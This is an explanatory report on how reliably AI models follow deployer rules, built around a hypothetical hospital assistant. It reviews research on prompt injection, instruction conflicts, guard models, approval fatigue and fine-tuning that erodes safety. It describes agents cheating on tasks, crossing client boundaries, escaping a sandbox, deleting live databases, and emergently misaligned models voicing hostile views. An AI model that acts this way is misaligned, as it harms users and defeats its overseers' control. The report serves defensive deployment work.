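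Training also makes some changes to prompt wording less useful. Repeating the rule after the user's message, much like the reminder that Lei and colleagues tested, made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. With the retrained model, similar measures improved robustness little and reduced capability more, and some made both worse. If the hospital adds a reminder for one model, it should check whether the reminder still helps with the next one.

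### How much models differ

OpenAI's experiment shows what training can do for one model. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of HiddenLayer, an AI security company, compared 32 configurations of models from several companies, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately. They wrote 2,323 test cases with conflicting instructions and ran each five times per configuration. In some, the user asks for something the system prompt forbids. In others, the user makes an ordinary request, but a tool returns material containing the conflicting instruction. The averages give each kind of rule equal weight.

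| Model | User conflicts | Tool conflicts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, medium reasoning | 98.3% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 95.6% | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| GPT 5.4, no reasoning | 94.0% | 81.2% | 87.6% |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 92.7% | 61.2% | 76.9% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 32.9% |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% | 77.1% |

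In a separate set of cases with no conflict, the models passed 96.6% of those built on system rules and 98.3% of those involving tools, so most of the failures in the table must come from the conflicts.

A good score on user conflicts does not reliably predict how a model treats a conflicting instruction in a document, as the results for Grok 4.20 show. Compliance also depends on settings. GPT 5.4 has the same weights at every level of reasoning, but its compliance in tool conflicts drops by 16 points when reasoning is off. A hospital that turned reasoning off to get faster replies might make the model less likely to follow the hospital's own rule. Open-weight models did worse on average than closed ones, but Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B beat most of the closed models, so an organization can keep the weights in-house without accepting a model that ignores its system prompt.

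Models followed some kinds of rules much more reliably than others. When users' instructions conflicted with the system prompt, models kept rules about permitted topics and opinions 93.8% of the time on average. They obeyed a ban on calling one named tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on calling any tool only 53.2% of the time. The hospital's rule resembles a limit on topics, so it may hold relatively well. If the hospital doesn't want its assistant to send emails, leaving the email tool disconnected would be safer than forbidding its use.

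Models also followed rules slightly less often when the user's request conflicted with them only by implication. In one scenario, the system prompt bans the word "example" and the user asks what "e.g." means. Mean compliance was 85.8% when users challenged a rule openly and 83.1% when they did so indirectly. The drop was larger for Grok 4.20 with reasoning, from 96.3% to 86.3%. The nurse who gives a patient's weight but not their age is making an indirect request.

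### What stricter wording does

McCauley and colleagues wrote the same system rules at three levels of strictness and compared them on 99 shared user conflicts. Mean compliance was 78.3% with a plain statement of the rule and 93.2% with added clauses telling the model to ignore attempts to override it. It fell to 85.0% with the third version, which also gave the model a scripted refusal.

The researchers scored the third version differently, so that fall doesn't show that it protected the rule less well. A reply now passed only if it kept the rule and gave the scripted refusal. A model that withheld the forbidden content but refused in its own words would pass under the second version and fail under the third. DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%, and its score doesn't distinguish refusals in the wrong words from replies that broke the rule.

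The hospital's rule also has two parts, since the assistant must withhold the dose and refer the nurse to a pharmacist. The hospital should count failures of each part separately, because a stated dose could harm a child, while a refusal that doesn't mention the pharmacist is mostly a nuisance.

Warnings about untrustworthy documents also helped, but some models improved much more than others. Mean compliance in tool conflicts was 63.4% with no warning in the system prompt, 69.3% with a brief one and 76.2% with a detailed one. Grok 4.20 with reasoning and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite both started at about 31%. With the detailed warning, Grok rose to 88.9% and Nova to only 35.2%. Both models received the same wording, so no deployer could have predicted the difference from it.

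### Three ways to break a rule

When the assistant states a dose it should have withheld, the reply alone doesn't show why. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, distinguish three causes. The model may have overlooked or misread the rule. It may have noticed the rule but decided that another instruction took priority, for instance because the user claimed to be a consultant. Or it may have reasoned correctly and then written a reply that broke the rule.

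To tell these apart, the two NVIDIA researchers used reasoning models whose written steps they could read. They took test cases with a known conflict and put zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system's rule and the user's conflicting request. A program graded the replies, and a language model read the reasoning behind each failure to find the first step that went wrong. Written reasoning may omit part of what produced a reply, so the researchers treat it as evidence rather than a complete record.

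The main cause of failure varied with the model, the task and the length of the conversation. On rules about format and wording, Qwen3.6-35B mostly misjudged which instruction had priority when one directly followed the other. As the conversation grew longer, a growing share of its failures came from overlooking the rule. In tests involving protected information, most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures came after it had reasoned correctly. In one case, the system prompt contained a secret access code that the model must not reveal, and the user asked for the instructions rewritten as pseudocode, an informal sketch of a program. The model's reasoning stated that the reply must not contain the access code, but the pseudocode included it.

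The hospital's assistant could fail in the same way by naming a dose while explaining that it cannot recommend that dose for a child. A tester who checks only whether the reply sounds like a refusal would miss this.

Models are often better at recognising a conflict between instructions than at acting on it. In another experiment, the system prompt told Gemma 4 31B to respond only in English, and the user's last message asked for a reply in French. Compliance with the English-only rule fell from 61.7% when one exchange was inserted before that request to zero when eight were. But when asked only whether the request conflicted with its instructions, the same model was almost always right, even after the longer conversations. Having a model check and revise its own draft reduced failures on format and wording rules by 81% to 99% across three models, but increased the typical response time by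 48%.

The three causes probably need different remedies. Shorter conversations or a repeated rule may help a model that overlooks its instructions, and more training on conflicting instructions should help one that ranks them wrongly. If the model reasons correctly but still gives a wrong reply, something has to check the reply before the nurse sees it.

### Prompt injection as a failure of priority

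A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a file. Under the hierarchy, it is a tool message, and a model that obeys it gives it more authority than its rank allows. OpenAI attributes both successful prompt injections and successful user overrides of the system prompt to the model following the wrong instruction.

Deciding what counts as an instruction is difficult because it depends on the task. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an email that asks when a company will release its next product. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the model should just report the question. If the user wants the model to answer the emails, the question becomes a request for information that the system prompt may forbid it to share. A deployer can also deliberately give a tool some authority, but a claim of authority in a document doesn't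 have the same effect. McCauley and colleagues mention a program that checks permissions, whose decisions the system prompt tells the model to obey.

In their tests, models were better at resisting hidden instructions to leak information than at resisting ones that looked harmless. Mean compliance was 80.3% for rules on disclosure, but only 49.8% when the hidden text tried to change the language or format of the reply, and 45.4% when it told the model to misreport what the document said. The last weakness should concern the hospital because if someone tampered with a page of the formulary, the assistant might misreport what it says about an adult medicine, and the rule about children's doses would not prevent this.

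Newer flagship models do much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model withstood 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-ranking instructions. It also withstood 99.79% of injections in outside content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models had nearly solved them. The company measured these rates with its own automated attackers, and it also trains its models against attackers of this kind. On a set of 1,810 attacks from the security firm Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

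Anthropic has reported similar progress. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios, and the attack success rate on Gray Swan's test was 2.0% after 15 attempts. The two companies may have used different safeguards and versions of the test, so these figures don't show which model is safer.

Results can also change completely with the setting. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every hidden instruction in the HiddenLayer tests, and VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's system card that all 200 attempts failed in one coding environment. But when the same model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, that chance was still 57.1%. A hospital that lets its assistant read web pages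 or operate other software needs test results for those uses.

Nor do near-perfect scores against attackers show how a model treats a nurse's ordinary question, which doesn't try to override anything.

### The provider's training determines the force of a prompt

The same system-prompt instruction can prevail in one model and lose in another. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models with conflicting instructions about such things as where to save a file, varying only how each instruction reached the model. In every Qwen model, a policy at the start of the system message lost most of its conflicts with later instructions. In gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI trained on the instruction hierarchy, the policy won most of the conflicts in which the model took any action. But when the task involved choosing a tool or a file,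 the policy did better in every model as a labelled user message than in the system or developer message.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) also found no common pattern across eight models. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and others favoured neither. In Llama 3.1 8B, which usually sided with the user, researchers could tell from the model's internal activity which instruction it would follow. By altering that activity, they raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0% without changing the prompt. They tried this on only four conflicts, all about format or style, so it may not work for a medical rule.

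Stating the order of priority in the prompt helps mainly when the model is already good at following it. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a directive that gave written documentation absolute precedence over a user's saved preferences, and describes such a directive as "a bias, not a guarantee". With the directive, gpt-oss followed the documentation in 97% to 100% of conflicts over facts, format and procedure, but Llama 3.1 8B's compliance on factual conflicts fell from 52% to 41%.

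The directive also had a dangerous side effect on one model, which had usually refused irreversible actions, such as deleting accounts, when the user's saved preferences prohibited them. The directive removed that protection. The hospital could make a similar mistake if it tried to keep the assistant's facts up to date by declaring that its formulary overrides everything else. If the formulary lists children's doses, the assistant might treat that declaration as permission to read them out.

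Providers also use system prompts for safety. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in its own chat service, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. But Anthropic also controls the model's training, while a hospital that rents a closed model controls only the prompt.

The differences between gpt-oss and Qwen could have many causes, since the models differ in much more than their training on instruction priority. The GPT-5-Mini experiment is better evidence because the researchers changed only the training. With the same safety policy in the same position, the model showed a tenth as much unsafe behaviour after the provider's additional training. The wording of the hospital's rule matters, but how reliably the assistant follows it depends heavily on training that the hospital did not do and, with a closed model, can't inspect. The hospital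 therefore has to measure compliance on the exact model and settings it will use, and measure again when the provider changes the version. With an open-weight model, it could also add its own rule to the IH-Challenge tasks and grading programs, which OpenAI has released, and train the model itself.

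## Written rules for agents, and limits enforced outside the model

When an agent breaks a rule, it may use its tools to send an email or change a patient's record before anyone reviews the action, whereas a careful reader can still reject a chatbot's bad reply.

Suppose the hospital turns its assistant into an agent and asks it to complete the medicine charts for a ward before the evening round. One patient is a four-year-old whose chart has no dose. In a chat, referring the user to the pharmacist would fully answer a question about that dose, but the agent can't complete the charts without breaking the rule.

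A long task also gives an agent many chances to break a rule. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) counted about 56 tool calls per task when they tested agents on hacking puzzles. If each call carried an independent 0.1% chance of a violation, the agent would break the rule in about 5% of tasks, or 43% if the chance were 1%. In practice the risk varies from call to call, because most calls give the agent no reason to break the rule and a few give it a strong one.

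### Rules that stand in the way of a goal

A model can describe a rule correctly in a chat and still break it once it has tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two models on the same requests and banking policy, with and without a tool for moving money. The policy capped each transfer at $1,000 and banned splitting a larger sum. In one example, the model refused in chat to move $2,000, but with the tool it made two transfers of $1,000. Llama 3.1 70B never recommended a violation in text, but with the tool it broke the policy or tried to in 12% to 85% of runs, depending on how the request was framed. Both models are old, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

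Agents also break a rule more often when they read it in a document than when the user states it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open-weight models office jobs at seven invented organisations, including a regional health system. An agent could complete each job only by breaking a rule, such as one requiring two signatures on a payment. Agents broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it and in 32.2% when it appeared in an internal procedure. The researchers then told the agents to keep going until the job was done, as the software around agents often does, and sent them back to work whenever they stopped early. The rates rose to 8.5% and 43.6%.

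The agents had rarely overlooked the document. In 98.3% of the violations of documented rules under this pressure, the rule had already appeared on the agent's screen, and in 89% of a sample, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Training on the instruction hierarchy may contribute to these violations, because a safety procedure in a file counts as a tool message and so ranks below the user's request. Even without the extra pressure, gpt-oss-120b broke 12.9% of user-stated rules and 64.9% of documented ones. GLM 5.3 broke only 1% of documented rules under the pressure. So the hospital should not expect an agent to obey a policy manual just because it has read it.

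A model may still break a rule written in its system prompt. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models as purchasing assistants that were told to watch costs. The system prompt also contained an environmental regulation that favoured certified suppliers, which charged nearly twice as much. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models. When the prompt said only that the regulation required certified suppliers, ten of the models complied every time. When it added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and 48% for Gemma 4 31B, while five models stayed at 100%. The hospital would do better to state its rule as an order than to explain what a breach would cost.

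### What a written ban on cheating achieves

Kouremetis and colleagues at the AI security company dreadnode measured how far a written ban restrains agents that have a reason to ignore it. They ran 22 models once each on 23 puzzles under three system prompts. One prompt didn't mention cheating. Another, the milder ban, instructed the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately and named some forbidden shortcuts. The stricter ban listed more shortcuts and said that using any of them would mean automatic failure.

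Agents attempted to cheat on 33.0% of tasks with no ban, 18.6% with the milder ban and 8.5% with the stricter one. Honest success rose from 26.1% of tasks with no ban to 36.0% with the milder ban and 34.4% with the stricter one. Without a ban, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles without a ban and had cheated on eight of them.

Only the two lower figures measure disobedience, because an agent can't disobey a ban that isn't in its prompt. Even 8.5% is high for a ban this explicit. Eight models still passed at least one puzzle by cheating under the stricter prompt, and in seven cases an agent mentioned the ban in its reasoning and then broke it.

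The effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted to cheat on 65.2% of tasks without a ban, 8.7% with the milder ban and none with the stricter one. Qwen3 Coder Next stayed at 17.4% throughout. Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 30.4% to 69.6% under the milder ban, then fell to zero under the stricter one. That rise coincided with unusually long sessions and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With one run per puzzle, a difference of four puzzles, or 17 percentage points, could be chance, so the overall decline is much better established than any one model's result.

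Warnings seem to help in other kinds of work too. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 1,072 simulated jobs in which a scripted user pressed them to overstep. On average, judge models rated 47.1% of the runs unsafe, and the rate was lower for most kinds of risk when the prompt stressed the agent's limits. However, the comparison prompt told agents they were trusted to act independently, which may explain part of the difference.

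### When the only route to the goal is forbidden

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), from another dreadnode team, gave eight models 30 simulated security inspections, each impossible to complete without crossing a boundary set by the client. In one, the agent had to check whether an ordinary account could read a restricted helpdesk ticket, without changing who owned any ticket. The agent could read the ticket only by reassigning it, so an agent that respected the boundary had to stop and report that it had failed.

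Any agent that delivered the answer had therefore crossed the boundary, which happened in 227 of 1,440 runs. A judge model read the remaining runs and flagged 331 more as violations. In some of these, the agent had crossed the boundary but found nothing, and in others it had found the answer but not submitted it.

| Model | Succeeded with no boundary | Crossed the stated boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 30.0% |
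| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 67.8% | 57.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | 54.4% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 39.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 24.4% |
| Trinity Large | 12.2% | 13.3% |

An expert who audited a sample found that the judge had caught every real violation but had also flagged about 9.5% of the clean runs. If q is the share of judged runs that were flagged and t is the share that were real violations, then q = t + 0.095(1 − t), so t = (q − 0.095)/0.905. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, q was 49.2%, which makes t about 43.9%. Proven violations made up 32.2% of that model's runs, so the corrected violation rate is 32.2% + 67.8% × 43.9%, or about 62%.

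The range of 13% to 66% is an upper bound on what a deployer should expect, because most real tasks can be finished within the rules. Trinity Large crossed the boundary least often, but its low rate is weak evidence of restraint because it could rarely complete the task even when everything was allowed. Claude Opus 4.8 is better evidence that a model can be both capable and restrained, since it was more capable than Sonnet 4.6 and crossed the boundary less than half as often. Rewriting the boundary as a formal contract made no consistent difference.

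The hospital can avoid giving its agent tasks like these. If it tells the agent to treat a child's chart as complete once the agent has marked it for the pharmacist, the agent can finish the ward's charts without stating a dose.

### Broken instructions in real use

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live company database during a freeze on changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The account comes from Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur who was testing the agent.

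*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI had told a model working on a programming contest to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the contest's documentation asked entrants to submit results to a public website. The agent was running in a sealed environment that kept it away from that site, but it found a flaw in the environment and submitted its results there. Agents in the Unfinished-Bench runs had ignored documents in favour of the user's request, while this agent ignored its instructions in favour of a document, but in both cases the agents followed whichever text led to a finished task.

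In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and a single command. The title quotes the agent's own explanation, which is also generated text and so poor evidence of what went wrong. The backups were lost too, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. According to Techzine, the agent had run into a login problem and used an access token that was meant for a limited job but carried broad permissions. A properly limited token would have prevented the deletion whether or not the agent followed its instructions.

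### Permissions and fixed checks

Limits enforced outside the model still work when the model doesn't follow its instructions. These limits use different information, so they can miss different problems.

| Limit | What goes in | What it decides | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld permissions | The agent's role and the stage of the task | Which tools and data the agent can reach | Misuse of the tools it has |
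| Fixed check in code | Particular facts, such as an age or an amount | Whether they meet a set condition | Facts that are absent or wrongly recorded |
| Human approval | A description of the proposed action | Whether the action goes ahead | Whatever a hurried reader overlooks |
| Guard model | The user's request and the proposed action or reply | Whether it looks like a violation | Unfamiliar wording and unclear consent |

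Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, compared giving agents a written rule with withholding the tools they needed to break it. Airline service agents had to obtain an explicit "yes" before changing a booking, and simulated customers at first told them to "just do it and stop asking". When the rule was only in the prompt, Claude Haiku 5.5 made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs and GPT-4.1 in 13 of 50. Sikaroudi's software then hid the tools for changing bookings until the customer's latest message contained a word such as "yes", and the unconfirmed changes stopped. Haiku's successful runs fell from 112 to 105 and GPT-4.1's rose from 20 to 22, but neither difference was statistically significant.

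The software was certain to score zero violations, because it unlocked the tools using the same test that defined a violation. A customer who wrote "yes, but not that one" would have unlocked them, so Sikaroudi recommends a confirmation button. The benchmark's usual scoring would not have revealed the unconfirmed changes. In one set of Haiku runs, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full marks because the booking ended up as expected.

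A fixed check in code always gives the same result for the same input, but it applies only the condition its author wrote. A check that compares each payment with a $1,000 limit will stop a payment of $2,000 but allow two of $1,000. It would have to add up payments over time to catch the pair.

A check can also hide how often an agent tries to break a rule. Yu and colleagues found that when the software in the banking experiment blocked forbidden transfers, Llama 3.1 still attempted them in 82% of runs that required some arithmetic. A bank that counted only completed transfers would have seen no problem. The hospital should log every blocked attempt, because frequent attempts mean it is relying entirely on the check.

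### Human approval

People who must approve many requests tend to stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A guard model blocked 89% of the same commands.

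The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so real staff may be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing routine approvals with its guard model. Users rejected 39% of the agent's overall plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to larger decisions. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises customers to review the agent's actions themselves.

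What a person says to an agent can also affect how often it breaks rules. In the paper that recounts the Slack incident, Lee and colleagues gave agents three tasks that were impossible within the rules. Telling the agents to keep going raised the violation rate across four models from 29.2% to 58.3%. Among the three open-weight models, the rate under this instruction was 68.8% when the agent worked alone and 65.3% when a simulated user replied that they trusted it. The rate fell to 41.7% when the simulated user asked at each checkpoint whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why.

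The hospital should therefore ask for approval rarely and in a form that requires thought. If the agent proposes a child's dose and the pharmacist only has to click "approve", the pharmacist may do so by reflex. Requiring the pharmacist to enter the dose instead means someone has to work it out.

### Guard models

A guard model can judge actions that a simple condition can't describe. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which fixed rules let through harmless actions, such as reading a file, and a guard examines riskier ones. The guard sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower pass reasons about those before deciding.

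The slower pass reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guard had detected the danger but treated a vague request from the user as permission.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with far worse results. Its 128 scenarios varied in how precisely the user specified the target and how much damage a mistake could do. The system let through 81% of the risky actions, including some that fixed rules allowed before the guard saw them. The guard missed 70.3% of the risky actions that reached it. This account is second-hand, and a language model did much of the labelling, so it deserves less weight than Anthropic's detailed report. But a guard can plausibly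 catch most obviously dangerous commands and still miss many whose danger depends on what the user meant.

Published accuracy figures may also be a poor guide to how guard models handle unfamiliar prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models that anyone can download. The best overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly judged 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 prompts that Young wrote for the test. The public prompts may have been in its training data. Young's prompts were also harder, since many disguised a harmful request as business or research, so the drop can't be attributed to unfamiliarity alone.

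Young recommends choosing guards whose accuracy drops least on new prompts, but a guard can have a small drop and still be inaccurate. The two guards with the smallest drops each scored about 50% on the new prompts, while a guard that blocked everything would have scored 93%, because 135 of the 145 new prompts deserved blocking. Both guards also misjudged more than a third of the harmless prompts in the full test. In more than a tenth of their responses, one of these guards and one other model answered the harmful request instead of judging it.

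Retrieved documents can change a guard's verdict even when they are harmless. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models on thousands of harmful questions, with and without relevant passages from Wikipedia. Adding the passages reversed 10.9% of verdicts on questions and 8.4% of verdicts on replies. Most reversals turned a correct verdict into a wrong one (72% of those on questions, and 64% of a hand-checked sample of those on replies). A single passage caused much of the effect, and asking the guards to reason harder helped only slightly. The hospital's assistant retrieves pages from the formulary, so its guard should see only the nurse's question and the reply, unless tests show that it needs the pages too.

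The guards in both studies check for general harms such as malware or fraud. They would probably not flag an ordinary dose of paracetamol, so the hospital would have to add its own rule to a guard's instructions and test it on questions from the hospital.

### A code check for children's doses

Suppose the hospital adds a program that runs a fixed check on the assistant's replies before the nurse sees them. The program takes the patient's age from the open record and searches the reply for a number followed by a unit such as "mg" or "ml". If the patient is under 18 and the reply contains a dose, the program withholds the reply and shows a referral to the pharmacist. Neither the system prompt nor anything the nurse types affects this check.

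The check depends on having the patient's correct age. A nurse may ask a general question with no record open, or ask about a newborn while looking at the mother's record. If the system stores a baby's age as 20 months and the program reads only the number, it will treat the baby as a 20-year-old. If the age is missing, a carelessly written program may treat the patient as 18 or over and allow the dose.

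The program could treat every unknown age as a child's, but it would then block ordinary questions about adult doses whenever no record is open. A better design might make the nurse select a patient, or confirm that the question is about an adult, before the assistant answers anything about doses, although a nurse in a hurry could still confirm incorrectly.

Like a grading program in training, the search for doses can miss a dose written in words, such as "half a tablet". It would also block a harmless reply that mentioned a child's medicine comes in 500 mg tablets. The check is much more reliable when the assistant acts as an agent and fills in a prescription form, because the form has separate fields for the patient and the dose. The program can then reject any entry in the dose field of a child's form, however the agent words the rest. Better still, the hospital can deny the agent write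 access to that field.

A guard model could cover some of the remaining gaps in free text. It might recognise that a patient who weighs 16 kilograms is probably a child, or that "half a tablet" is a dose. It would also make mistakes that the code doesn't, so the hospital would have to measure how the guard model, the code and the assistant work together.

The chance that a forbidden dose reaches the nurse is the chance that the assistant states one, multiplied by the chance that the outer limits then miss it. If the assistant states a dose in 2% of questions about children and the code check misses 10% of those replies, a dose gets through in 0.2% of questions. But the same wording in a question can make both fail. If half of the assistant's failures occur when the nurse gives a weight but no age and has no record open, a check that needs an age will miss all of those, and a dose gets through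 in at least 1% of questions. The hospital should therefore test the check on replies in which the assistant has broken the rule.

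## What fine-tuning changes in a model, and what it can damage

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which prompts, permissions and code checks leave unchanged. The hospital could use it to train the model to refer children's doses to the pharmacist by default. The same training can also change behaviour unrelated to medicines.

Suppose the hospital writes 2,000 training conversations, each with the system prompt s, a nurse's question x and the reply y that the hospital wants. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make those replies more probable. For one conversation, the loss it tries to reduce is

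L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | s, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is the penalty from pretraining, except that the software usually counts only the tokens of the reply.

For preference training, the hospital would pair each referral with a reply that states the dose. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, widens the gap between their log-probabilities in favour of the referral. The loss depends only on this gap, so it can fall even while both replies become less likely, as long as the log-probability of the reply stating the dose falls faster. A variant called ORPO adds the supervised loss on the referral, which keeps its probability from falling.

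### Low-rank adapters

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of computer memory, so many deployers train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. For a matrix of weights W, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, A and B, and the model then uses

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Training changes A and B but not W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank r = 16, A has 16 rows of 4,096 numbers and B has 4,096 rows of 16, for a total of 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W. The constant α sets the adapter's strength. With α = 32, the software doubles BA before adding it to W. A hospital that runs its own model can switch the adapter off to get the original model back.

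An adapter with few numbers can still have wide effects. At every step of every reply, W multiplies a list of numbers v, and the adapter adds (α/r)BAv to the result, whether v comes from a question about paracetamol or a request for a poem. The loss covers only the hospital's examples, so it doesn't keep that addition small on other inputs. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning and found similar shifts on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers have produced broad misbehaviour with a single rank-1 adapter, which would contain 8,192 numbers for a matrix of this size.

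Like a prompt, training examples make a referral more likely but can't guarantee one. The training loss doesn't measure replies to questions outside the training set. If all 2,000 conversations give the child's age, two models could fit them equally well, yet when a question gives a weight of 16 kilograms instead of an age, one might refer the user while the other states a dose.

### What a model learns from its examples

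Murray and colleagues traced several odd habits of Tülu 3 to its published training data. The model denied true statements about inventions, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. This habit came from about 250 examples that correct questions with a false premise, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to react to the form of the question. Tülu 3 also answered formally worded questions with computer code. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses come from one collection of coding problems.

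The researchers then retrained the model on different mixtures. Removing the misleading examples reduced the false denials, and so did adding correctly answered questions about real inventions. With every mixture, the model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. The extra examples take little effort to write, but someone has to notice the pattern first.

The hospital could easily create a pattern like this. If its examples about children mention kilograms and its examples about adults don't, the model may learn to refer every question that mentions kilograms. The hospital should therefore pair each question about a child with a nearly identical question about an adult, answered in the ordinary way.

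### Safety loss from harmless data

Providers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and later fine-tuning can weaken that training even when the new data are harmless. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama 2 7B directly. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that the providers' policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that received the worst rating. Each comparison used the same system prompt before and after fine-tuning.

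| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After | Llama 2 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 10 examples of an "absolutely obedient" assistant | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.2% |

The last two rows show deliberate attacks. Training on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and OpenAI's moderation filter flagged none of the ten examples of obedience. The Alpaca and Dolly rows matter more to the hospital because Qi and colleagues trained those models only to be helpful. Higher learning rates (larger adjustments at each step) and smaller batches of examples generally made the damage worse.

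These models are old, but the problem has also turned up in newer kinds of system. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three models that accept audio. Training on selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of attacks from below 10% to as much as 87%.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations from earlier research. Safety training may mostly affect the first few tokens of a reply and depend on a small share of the weights. If so, examples that teach a model to start every reply helpfully could undo much of that training. Half of the hospital's examples would teach the model to decline, so the hospital might see less damage than Qi and colleagues did, but it would have to test for that.

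### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, researchers reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. But it also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of ordinary questions, such as that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The rate for the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

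Betley and colleagues ran control experiments to look for the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The researchers therefore suspected that the apparent intent behind the examples mattered more than the code. The misaligned models still usually refused openly harmful requests, so a refusal test like the one Qi and colleagues used could miss the misalignment.

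Later work found the effect in other fields, including medicine, but it was less consistent than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the 20% came from eight questions selected afterwards for their interesting answers. On 48 questions the original team had chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the effect in GPT-4o with 240 new prompts. They then trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, each with two random seeds, and compared them with versions trained on secure code. Only two models were significantly worse both times, and both had more than 200 billion weights.

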